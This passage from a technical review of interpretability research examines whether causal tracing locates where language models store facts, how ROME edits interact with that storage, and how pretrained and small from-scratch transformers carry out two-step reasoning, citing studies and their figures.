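At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Edits are usually made in layers 4 to 9, and they worked there even though many facts had their strongest traces outside those layers.

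The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains. The choice of layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so the choice of layer probably explains so much because ROME does worse at the last layer. The near-perfect scores at the other layers also left little variation for the tracing effect to explain.

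Results with other methods show that this ceiling is only part of the explanation. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, some of which they designed to resemble tracing more closely. For each task, the table gives the method that tracing helped most.

| Goal of the edit | Method | $R^2$, layer only | $R^2$, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer | Fine-tuning five layers | 0.775 | 0.777 |
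| Give the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | ROME | 0.294 | 0.310 |
| Make the true answer less likely | Fine-tuning one layer | 0.643 | 0.646 |
| Make the true answer more likely | Fine-tuning five layers | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Give the true answer even though noise hides the subject | Fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

All of these leave much of the variation unexplained, yet tracing never added more than 0.032 to the share explained. It added most in the last task, which copies the conditions of the tracing experiment and has no practical use. The results were similar for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, when facts were located by setting activations to zero instead, and in GPT-2 XL, which is a small model.

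### How an edit can succeed in the wrong place

One reply is that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. Tracing finds activations that carry information about the answer, while editing requires finding weights that can be changed to alter it. Hase and colleagues favor this reading, and they don't conclude that the traces are wrong. If it is right, however, a successful edit no longer confirms where a fact is stored, and Meng and colleagues lose one of their two lines of evidence.

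Another possibility is that an edit overrides the stored fact, because a strong enough signal from one layer can outweigh what several others contribute to the residual stream. Hase and colleagues put the idea this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles the earlier suggestion that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues still found it surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and randomly rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

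The two replies are compatible. Tracing may correctly show where the answer becomes available in an ordinary run, while ROME creates a new, stronger source of a different answer elsewhere.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues showed in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (October 2024) that tracing gives different results in the two cases. They first examined the 1,209 prompts behind the original conclusions about GPT-2 XL. For 510 of them, the model could probably have relied on a shortcut such as the form of a name. Another 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact.

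The researchers then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two larger models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

- Exact recall: correct answers about well-known subjects, with no sign of a shortcut. The answer had to be among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question.
- Shortcuts: consistent answers about invented people, whom the model cannot have learned about.
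- Guesses: answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that did not persist across wordings.
- Ordinary text: sentences from Wikipedia whose next word is not a fact.

In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Ordinary text had its strongest effects in late layers at the end of the prompt, and guesses also depended on those layers. No position stood out for shortcuts. The larger models gave similar results.

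Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject confirmed the contrast. It lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text.

When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal parts, the average trace again peaked in the middle layers, even though 67% of the prompts did not show this peak by themselves. This is probably because the model is more confident when it recalls a fact, so the recall prompts dominate the average. An average trace can therefore make it look as if a model retrieves every answer from its middle layers when it does so for only a third of them.

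These results strengthen the original account of recall but narrow its scope. They share some of its weaknesses because Saynova and colleagues used the same noise and the same windows of layers. Their 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL are rewordings of only 191 facts. Within each set of prompts, the results also varied with the probability of the prediction, so confidence may explain part of the difference between recall and guessing.

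Mixed samples may also have distorted the comparison between tracing and editing. Hase and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J completed correctly, but a correct answer can come from a shortcut or a lucky guess, in which case there is no stored fact to locate. Repeating their test only on cases of exact recall would show whether the correlation improves.

### Later tests of editing in GPT-2 XL

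Several studies from 2026 used GPT-2 XL again. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a corrected version of ROME to search for the best layer at which to edit each fact, then compared the results with editing every fact at one fixed layer. On the dataset introduced by Meng and colleagues, the fixed layer scored 98.7% and the individually chosen layers 100%. On a harder set drawn from biographies, the fixed layer scored 82.6%, the individually chosen layers 89.0%, and layers selected by causal tracing 68.9%.

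Editing the same layer works for nearly every fact, even though tracing locates facts at different depths. Either the traces are wrong and the facts are all stored at about the same depth, or the best layer to edit depends mainly on the model and the editing method rather than on where each fact is stored. In either case, tracing is a poor guide to where to edit.

The traced location also depends on the prompt's wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, used three prompts to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They located it at layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. The model's weights are the same for every prompt, so at least part of the difference must come from how the model processes each sentence. These are single examples from a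 software demonstration, and they show only that such shifts occur.

Benz and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL at layer 17 to give Elon Musk's birthplace as Germany. They converted the residual stream into word scores at each layer. In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) became the top word only at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24, so the model seemed to process the new answer differently from the old one.

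The best evidence for overriding comes from Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They trained a single mask to undo 3,000 different ROME edits by setting selected weights in the edited matrix to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the weights. On 1,700 edits not used in training, the model preferred the original answer in 82% of cases with the mask and 0.2% without it.

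The edits also produced unusually strong signals. In the original model, the MLP layer at the editing site added 0.13 to the logit of the true answer. After editing, it added 4.55 to the logit of the false one, about 35 times as much. Later attention layers also promoted the false answer, while later MLP layers behaved much as before. The average probability of the answer was 4.5% for the original facts and 87% for the edited ones.

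Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress facts instead of overwriting them. The return of the old answers supports this, but it does not show where the facts were stored. They could be in other layers or in the 90% of the edited matrix that the mask did not change. Some of the restored answers may also be shortcuts, since the edits came from the dataset in which Saynova and colleagues found many shortcuts.

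If an edit adds a new source of information in one layer, it should be more fragile than a fact learned from many texts. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) provides some support for this. Edits survived further training better when the researchers did not change the edited layer, while the survival of facts from the original training depended less on which layers changed. The paper suggests that edited facts are stored in the edited layer and that original facts are spread over several layers.

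### How many layers a fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that can produce a fact. They used two larger models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters, and gave each model 2,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first froze the vectors at Merkel's name after a given layer and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Next, they tried skipping layers by feeding the output of one layer directly into a later one. The skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer stayed "German", the model did not need Merkel's activations in those layers.

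On average, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. Almost every fact needed several layers. About 79% of the paths in Qwen skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in Llama, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better. For more than 80% of the facts in each model, the researchers also found an alternative path that was longer and ended deeper in the model.

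Hochman and colleagues infer that the models store each fact across several layers, and suggest that this explains the puzzle about editing. If the subject's vector has to pass through a series of steps, an edit at any of them can change the answer, whether or not the edited layer stores anything.

The inference about storage is open to doubt, because a model must join the pieces of a name before it can retrieve a fact about it. Llama 2 took until layer 5 or 6 to join the pieces of longer words, about as deep as the paths in Llama 3.1. So some of the layers may be building the name rather than retrieving the fact. Hochman and colleagues checked whether the vectors along each path could make the model write out the full name, and they did so in only about 13% of Llama's paths. But this check doesn't settle the matter, because a vector can be useful to later layers before it is recognizable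 as a word. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the models may never use the alternative paths in an ordinary run.

Training seems to partly determine how separately a model stores its facts. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares two versions of a 12-layer model whose pretraining organized the same kind of knowledge differently. After 60 ROME updates, 4.2% of the facts about other people had changed in one version and 2.1% in the other. Three newer editing methods showed a similar gap. The location of a fact in one model may therefore reflect that model's training as much as its architecture.

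### Where the dispute stands

As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that causal tracing is a poor way to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues' finding has held up in GPT-2 XL, and the work on masks offers a plausible mechanism. Researchers still disagree about where the original facts are stored. Traces of exact recall in GPT-2 XL are consistent with storage in a cluster of middle MLP layers, but nobody has shown that a single layer holds a given fact, and experiments in larger models suggest that several layers do.

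Locating facts is sometimes useful for editing them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting text from left to right. In one of these models, LLaDA, editing tended to succeed more often at layers with larger tracing effects, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. These correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so even the high one is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results.

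A stronger counterexample is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), which studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers identified the components that look up a fact and those that later extract the answer. Edits confined to the lookup components were more durable than edits at locations chosen by their effect on the output. The models were less likely to give the old answers when prompted in other ways, and retraining them on half of the edited facts revived the rest more slowly or not at all. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit works immediately, which is possible by overriding the stored fact. A lasting edit may require changing the fact itself, in which case the fact's location would matter.

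### From facts to definitions

The last token of a term is a sensible place to look for its definition, as it is for facts about a name. The warning about mixed samples also applies to definitions, because a trace averaged over many terms may describe only the terms the model has learned well.

Shortcuts could be an even bigger problem for definitions. A model can complete "A bookshop is a kind of" with "shop" by copying part of the word, and it can guess from the ending that a "cardiologist" is a doctor. Invented words would help detect this, as invented people did for facts. If a model also completes "A blentologist is a" with "doctor", its answer about cardiologists is weak evidence that it has stored a definition.

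The middle layers are a less certain guess. Many common words are single tokens, so a model does not have to assemble them from parts, as it does with "Space Needle", and might retrieve their meaning earlier. A model also sees common words in far more contexts than most names, and it may learn their meaning mainly from use rather than from explicit definitions. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that research on editing has focused on facts because they are easy to test, which leaves open whether other kinds of learning follow the same pattern.

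*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) also points out that the standard account of recall assumes one answer for each subject and relation. Questions about who held an office in a given year have several candidates, and the model has to use the date to select among them. An ambiguous word such as "bat" similarly requires the model to choose among meanings. An experiment that finds where GPT-2 XL recalls the city of the Space Needle does not involve such a choice.

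## Two-step questions in pretrained models

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can combine the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this kind of prompt a two-hop question. Texas, which links the two facts but does not appear in the prompt, is called the bridge entity.

### The sequential account

The simplest account has the model take the steps in order:

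1. In the early layers, at the token "Dallas", the model retrieves Texas.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry this result to the last token, "is".
3. In the later layers, the model uses the result to retrieve Austin.

This would explain how a model can store both facts and still fail the two-step question. Suppose it identifies Texas in layer 15 but can only look up the capital of Texas in layers 5 to 10. Those earlier layers have already run by then. A direct question about Texas avoids the problem because the word is already in the prompt.

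Ordinary patching can't confirm that a model answers in two steps. If the corrupted prompt has "Chicago" instead of "Dallas", restoring the residual stream at the city in early layers, or at the last token in late layers, should recover "Austin". But a model that had memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin would give the same results.

A better experiment would change only the bridge, by taking a vector for "Illinois" from an unrelated sentence and inserting it at "Dallas". On the sequential account, the model should answer "Springfield" if the patch comes before later positions have used that vector, and "Austin" if it comes afterward. This result would show that the later layers can take the second step from a bridge at that position. Researchers would also need evidence that the model puts a bridge there without the patch.

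### Evidence for each step

Some of the earliest evidence comes from small models. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large on 106 handwritten pairs of prompts, such as "The Great Barrier Reef is located off the coast of" and "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". Describing the subject instead of naming it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 15.7% to 8.7% in GPT-2 small and from 28% to 15.7% in GPT-2 large.

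The researchers then added a vector for the missing name to the output of one attention layer. In GPT-2 small, this raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. The largest gain they reported was 424%. Adding vectors for common words instead usually lowered the probability of the right answer.

The gains fit the idea that the models fail because they do not find the bridge, but a simpler explanation is that the added vector directly raises the probability of the answer. Sakarvadia and colleagues built this vector from the unembedding matrix, so it also pushes the output toward the words in the name and words with similar vectors, perhaps including "Australia". An answer can also remain improbable after a large relative gain. On 1,000 automatically generated two-hop prompts, both models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.2% or less.

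Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the bridge is Stevie Wonder. Changes such as replacing "Thriller" with "Superstition" raised the model's internal score for the bridge's name in about 70% of cases. Artificially raising that score brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names the bridge, in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred for about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance.

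That overlap is weak evidence of whether the steps are connected, because the two effects would coincide in 70% × 60% = 42% of cases even if they were unrelated. The evidence was much stronger for some kinds of question. For up to 23% of the 52 kinds, the model seemed to take both steps on more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

### "Hopping Too Late"

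Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of the sequential account in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied six models, none of them small, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

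They used a method called Patchscopes to detect the bridge. They wrote a second prompt that listed several names, each with a short description, and ended in a placeholder "x". They then replaced the placeholder with a vector from the question and had the model continue the text. If it wrote "John Lennon", they counted the vector as containing the bridge.

The table covers questions that the models answered correctly. It shows the average layer at which each item first became readable and, in parentheses, how often it became readable at all.

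| Model | Layers | Bridge, at "Imagine" | Bridge, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
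| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In every model, the bridge appeared at the end of the description well before the answer appeared at the last token. Attention knockout and two other tests indicated that information moved between these positions in 78% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers. But in three of the six models, the answer became readable at the last token, on average, before the bridge did. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't rule out the sequential account. They suggest, though, that the bridge need not be readable at the last token before the answer is.

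Patchscopes may also make the bridge seem to appear in an earlier layer than it does, because the vector passes through more layers after it enters the second prompt, and those layers may retrieve the bridge. Biran and colleagues also tried every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time, which made the method more likely to find the bridge.

### Copying late states back

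Biran and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong although it answered both halves correctly. If these failures happen because the bridge arrives too late, the bridge should appear later in them than in the successes. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 in the failures and layer 8.9 in the successes. In the other models the difference was at most about two layers, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia-6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

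Back-patching tested this more directly by copying a vector from a late layer into an earlier one, so that it passed through the intervening layers again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the patched position (the end of the description or the last token).

These rates are upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Some rescues may have happened by chance, and a comparison with vectors from unrelated questions would have shown how many. The results still establish that the models often have what they need to answer, but they are weaker evidence that the models failed because they identified the bridge entity too late.

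In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) avoided choosing layers for each question by studying Ouro, a family of models that run the text through the same stack of layers four times. The prompts stated who had which box and what color each box contained, then asked, for example, "What color is in Bob's box?" The smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, chose among four colors. After one pass, it answered 58% of these questions correctly, compared with nearly all questions that needed only one of the facts. After three passes, it answered 94% of the two-fact questions correctly, so the extra passes helped mainly with combining facts.

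Mu and Wang then copied the last token's attention queries from the third pass into the first. This corrected 90% of the errors that the third pass had fixed, while queries from another question corrected 24%, about the rate of guessing. On natural questions with the relevant passages supplied, the same patch corrected only 7.4% of errors in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and queries from another question corrected 6.3%. A lack of depth can evidently cause two-step failures, but the mechanism in the artificial task may not operate on ordinary text. The prompts also contained all the facts, so the model did not have to retrieve any from its weights.

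### Answers that appear before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues challenged the sequential account with questions of up to four hops. They applied Patchscopes to questions that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. If the models finish each step before starting the next, the answer should never become readable before the first bridge. The table shows the average layer at which each first became readable.

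| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject's last token | Answer, at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Only the last row reverses the expected order, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. This reversal is more common in individual questions in Llama 3 8B. Among questions where both items were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

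Some of these early answers may be accidental. Liu and colleagues note that vectors from early layers can produce nearly random text, which may happen to contain a common country or city. The earliest appearance of an answer is especially sensitive to this because one accidental match can determine it. When the researchers discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the questions, the four-hop inversion shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. Applying the filter question by question reduced it to 0.8 layers.

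Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call a recall-and-extract account. Early MLP layers bring up many related facts at once, and attention heads in later layers select the answer from among them. Recall occurs at every token, including the last one, where the context may suggest the answer before the model has found the bridge. The words "capital", "state" and "Dallas" might together bring up "Austin" without Texas. In their notation, the model's answer combines several routes $\pi$:

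$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \pi, \text{prompt})$$

A pretrained model can answer a two-step question by going through the bridge entities in order or by recalling the answer directly. The sequential account therefore describes only the most common route.

This changes how two earlier results read:

- Attention knockout: blocking attention from the description to the last token was supposed to stop the bridge from getting through. It also removes the context that would help the last token recall the answer directly, so the model could fail even if no bridge was on its way.
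- Back-patching: inserting a late vector in an early layer was supposed to give the second step more time. It may instead strengthen a weak early signal for the answer, which later heads can then select.

Both readings are possible, so these two methods provide weaker evidence. But the recall-and-extract account includes no prediction of how much each route contributes, so almost any mixture of results would fit it.

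Its causal evidence also differs between the two models. Liu and colleagues copied activations from a run with a noisy subject into the clean run and measured the damage. In GPT-J, early-layer patches at the last few tokens did more damage than patches at the subject, as direct recall would predict. In Llama 3 8B, the model with the inversion, they did much less damage. For two-hop questions, the average order in both models matches the sequential account's prediction.

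### Replacing the bridge

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran an experiment similar to the one with "Illinois" described above. Shi tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about, for example, the head of state of a person's country. Shi got a vector for a country by running the model on a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan", then inserted the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the person's country.

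On 213 questions, Shi used a vector for an entity other than the true bridge. For example, if Japan replaces the person's real country, the correct answer becomes Japan's head of state. The models gave the answer for the new entity in 57% to 68% of cases, although they had answered only 43% to 51% of the original questions correctly. A direct link from the person to the answer can't explain the new answers, because the prompt still named the same person.

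In a separate test with the true bridge, inserting its vector in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B helped the model answer, but inserting it in late layers did not. In Qwen3-8B, the effective layers were 6 to 12. When Shi blocked attention to the bridge from a given layer onward, Qwen2.5-7B kept at least 90% of its correct answers only if the block began at layer 24 of 28 or later. The model therefore starts to use the bridge early and continues for much of its depth, so no single layer separates the first step from the second.

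These results support the second half of the sequential account more strongly than back-patching does. The later layers can look up a fact about an entity that the prompt does not name if the right vector is present early enough. It is less certain how often a model relies on such a vector in an ordinary run, because the patch supplies a clean one that the model might not have produced.

### The two-hop circuit in GPT-2 large

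*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a small pretrained model. The researchers drew 100 two-hop questions at random from the public benchmark MQuAKE and analyzed them in GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers. In a typical pair of prompts, one was about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship (Portugal) and the other was about the head of state of Lionel Messi's (Argentina).

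They scored connections between components with a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k/5}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, and $k/5$ is how far the input has moved toward the clean one. Three groups of layers stood out:

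| Layers | Components with high scores | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | MLP layers | Retrieving the first fact |
| 17–22 | MLP layers | Possibly combining the facts |
| 29–35 | Attention heads and MLP layers | Moving information and producing the answer |

The pattern resembles the sequential account, but the layers' roles are guesses based on depth. Busigin and Pinter found that GPT-2 large needs many of its early layers to join the pieces of a word, so the MLP layers in the first group may be assembling the name "Fernando Santos" rather than retrieving "Portugal".

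Exact patching supports a more cautious conclusion. Zhao and colleagues restored each of the 720 heads separately and measured recovery on both the question about the bridge ("The country of citizenship of Fernando Santos is") and the full question. Only 54 heads recovered at least 1% of the gap on either question. Of these, 14 mattered at least twice as much for the bridge as for the final answer, 9 mattered at least twice as much for the final answer as for the bridge, and 31 contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for the heads that favored the bridge and 31 for those that favored the final answer, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

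The shift in depth is real but hard to interpret, because the bridge score comes from a different prompt. In that prompt, Portugal is the answer, so the model must move it to the last token and produce it. Heads that do this around layer 23 may play no part in finding Portugal when the question goes on to ask for its head of state. The large overlap is more informative. Most heads with a measurable effect serve both questions, so GPT-2 large does not have a separate set of heads for each step. Zhao and colleagues describe the two computations as distinguishable but distributed.

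The choice of questions adds further doubt, because a random sample can include many that GPT-2 large cannot answer. The very low probabilities that Sakarvadia and colleagues measured suggest that their sample does. On such questions, a component may affect which of two wrong or unlikely names scores higher without taking part in a successful chain of reasoning.

### Why an edited fact may not reach the answer

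If a model combined facts freely, changing one fact would change every answer that depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that, after ROME edits, GPT-2 large gave the new answer to 53% of direct questions but answered only 17% of two-hop questions in line with the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 61.5% and 18%.

The reason may depend on which fact changes. Suppose an edit gives Texas a new capital. ROME ties the new answer to the neuron values that one layer computes at the word "Texas". The question about Dallas doesn't contain that word, so those values may never occur in that layer, and the model may look up the old capital elsewhere.

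A model edited to place Dallas in Illinois may learn to answer "Illinois" when asked where Dallas is without changing the vector that later layers read at "Dallas". Shi found this pattern after fine-tuning 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on new facts. The models stated the new fact correctly in 97% to 100% of cases but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 38% of questions, up from 23% before training. Replacing that vector with one for the new entity roughly doubled the accuracy, from between 21% and 28% to about 55%, because the second step still worked but had been using the old bridge.

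Zhao and colleagues conclude that an edit must change the routes between components as well as the stored fact. In GPT-2 large, training only the MLP layers gave 59% on direct questions and 26% on multi-hop questions. Training only the circuit they had identified gave 73% and 68%.

Those figures overstate how well the edited model combines facts. Shi points out that many MQuAKE questions end in the edited fact, including 241 of 300 in one sample of two-hop questions. The right answer to these questions is the word the model has just learned to produce, so the model can score well by repeating that word without using a bridge.

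### Neurons for the state and its capital

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the question about Dallas to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a gradient method to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's top five predictions. For this question, 257 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed the threshold. Using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, they picked 23 with clear meanings and sorted them into six groups.

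| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Capital" | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| "State" | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 (two neurons) |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 (two neurons) |
| Say "Austin" | 3 | 30, 31 (two neurons) |

The groups, from Dallas to Austin, appear in roughly the order that the sequential account predicts. The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state, as expected if those neurons represent the bridge and other components supply the instruction to name a capital.

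A single neuron in layer 23, from the group that promotes capitals, had a similarly specific effect. Across 50 questions about different cities, adjusting it changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had evidently found the state but not its capital. If it linked cities directly to capitals, there would be no particular reason for the state to appear.

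The result looks neat partly because the researchers selected the 23 neurons whose descriptions made sense to them and chose the steering factor for each group. The other 234 neurons also contributed. Steering shows that the 23 neurons influence the answer in the expected direction, but nobody has shown that they could produce it without the others.

### A chain of steps or a distributed process

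In models with about 7 billion parameters or more, two-hop reasoning looks more like a chain of fairly local steps than a process spread evenly through the network. Changing the bridge entity at one position changes the final answer to match, and intervening on a few neurons can remove the bridge or make the model stop one step early. The steps are local in that identifiable positions and small groups of components have large, specific effects. However, the steps span multiple layers and overlap in depth, and the model may also recall some answers directly.

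Attention heads in much larger models fit this description. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) identified heads that connect the two facts in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Removing a general set of these heads increased the model's loss on two-hop questions 39 to 89 times as much as removing random heads. Each model also had sets specific to each of five languages, with almost no heads in common. A step can therefore depend on only a few components for any one question, even though the model uses different components for another question.

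The evidence for small pretrained models is much weaker. In GPT-2 large, single heads have small effects and most serve both parts of the question, which suggests a distributed process. But the model may be too poor at two-step questions for its circuit to represent two-step reasoning at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such poor performance. Its test listed three people's birth years, stated that three other people were born in the same years as them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Among models pretrained on general text, only those with 8 billion parameters did clearly better than guessing, with about 50% accuracy compared with 33% by chance. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

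Researchers who want to study a small model that reliably reasons in two steps usually train one for the purpose. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines one such model and places the transition from the first step to the second at around layer 5.

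## Multi-step reasoning in small models trained from scratch

When a pretrained model answers "Austin" to the question about Dallas, it may have learned a direct link between the two cities, and nobody can check every training document to rule this out. Researchers who train a small model from scratch write all the facts and rules in its data, so they can leave some combinations out. If no training example pairs a question with its two-step answer, the model can't have memorized that answer. The researchers also know what every intermediate result should be, which lets them swap in a different one and predict how the answer should change.

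The price is realism. In most of these experiments, each item is a single made-up token and the data contain no ordinary language. (The small-model studies below number layers from 1, so layer 5 is the fifth.)

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) give an early and unusually complete account of a reasoning algorithm. They trained a model with 1.2 million parameters, six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists the edges of a random tree with 16 nodes, then names a goal and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

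The difficulty is that a node may have two branches, and the model can't choose between them until it knows which one contains the goal. Starting from the goal avoids the choice, because every node has only one parent. The model learned to work backward:

1. In layer 1, the head copies each parent node to the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position.
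2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends at the goal and copies the parent.
3. Each later layer does the same with the node that the previous layer found. Layer 6 can therefore reach a node five edges above the goal.

Suppose the root is 1, the goal is 9, and the edges include 1→4, 4→7 and 7→9. The model finds node 7 in layer 2, and in layer 3 it finds node 4, which is the node to write next.

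To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the height this head should reach. If the head passes on that node and nothing else of importance, the replacement should not worsen the model's predictions. They scored the result with the usual recovery formula, using the model's loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) instead of the logit difference. A recovery of 0% would mean the model predicted no better than one that gives every token the same probability. For paths of up to five edges, recovery was close to 100%. This test, known as causal scrubbing, is more demanding than ordinary patching because the hypothesis has to predict which differences between two prompts don't matter.

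In this model, one head in one layer carries out each step, while a long chain uses every layer. The steps are this localized partly because the model has only one head per layer, so it could not divide a step among several heads in the same layer.

When the goal is more than five edges away, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, then joins them at the last position. Replacing the activations at those tokens after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none at five, but a large effect on longer ones. As a fallback, the last two layers favor children of the current node that have children of their own, a reasonable heuristic because a dead end can't lead to the goal.

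### Reasoning that appears long after memorization

The tree model gets all its facts from the prompt. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights. Their main model uses the GPT-2 design, with 8 layers and about 57 million parameters excluding embeddings. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts. A two-step question combines two facts. For example, facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together answer the question of when Barack's wife was born.

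The training data contained all 40,000 single facts. The researchers also built two-step examples for 95% of these facts, using some of the examples for training and keeping the rest for testing. The other 5% of facts appeared in training only as single facts.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, with accuracy above 99%. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of the new questions built from the 95%. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call such late generalization grokking. On questions built from the other 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

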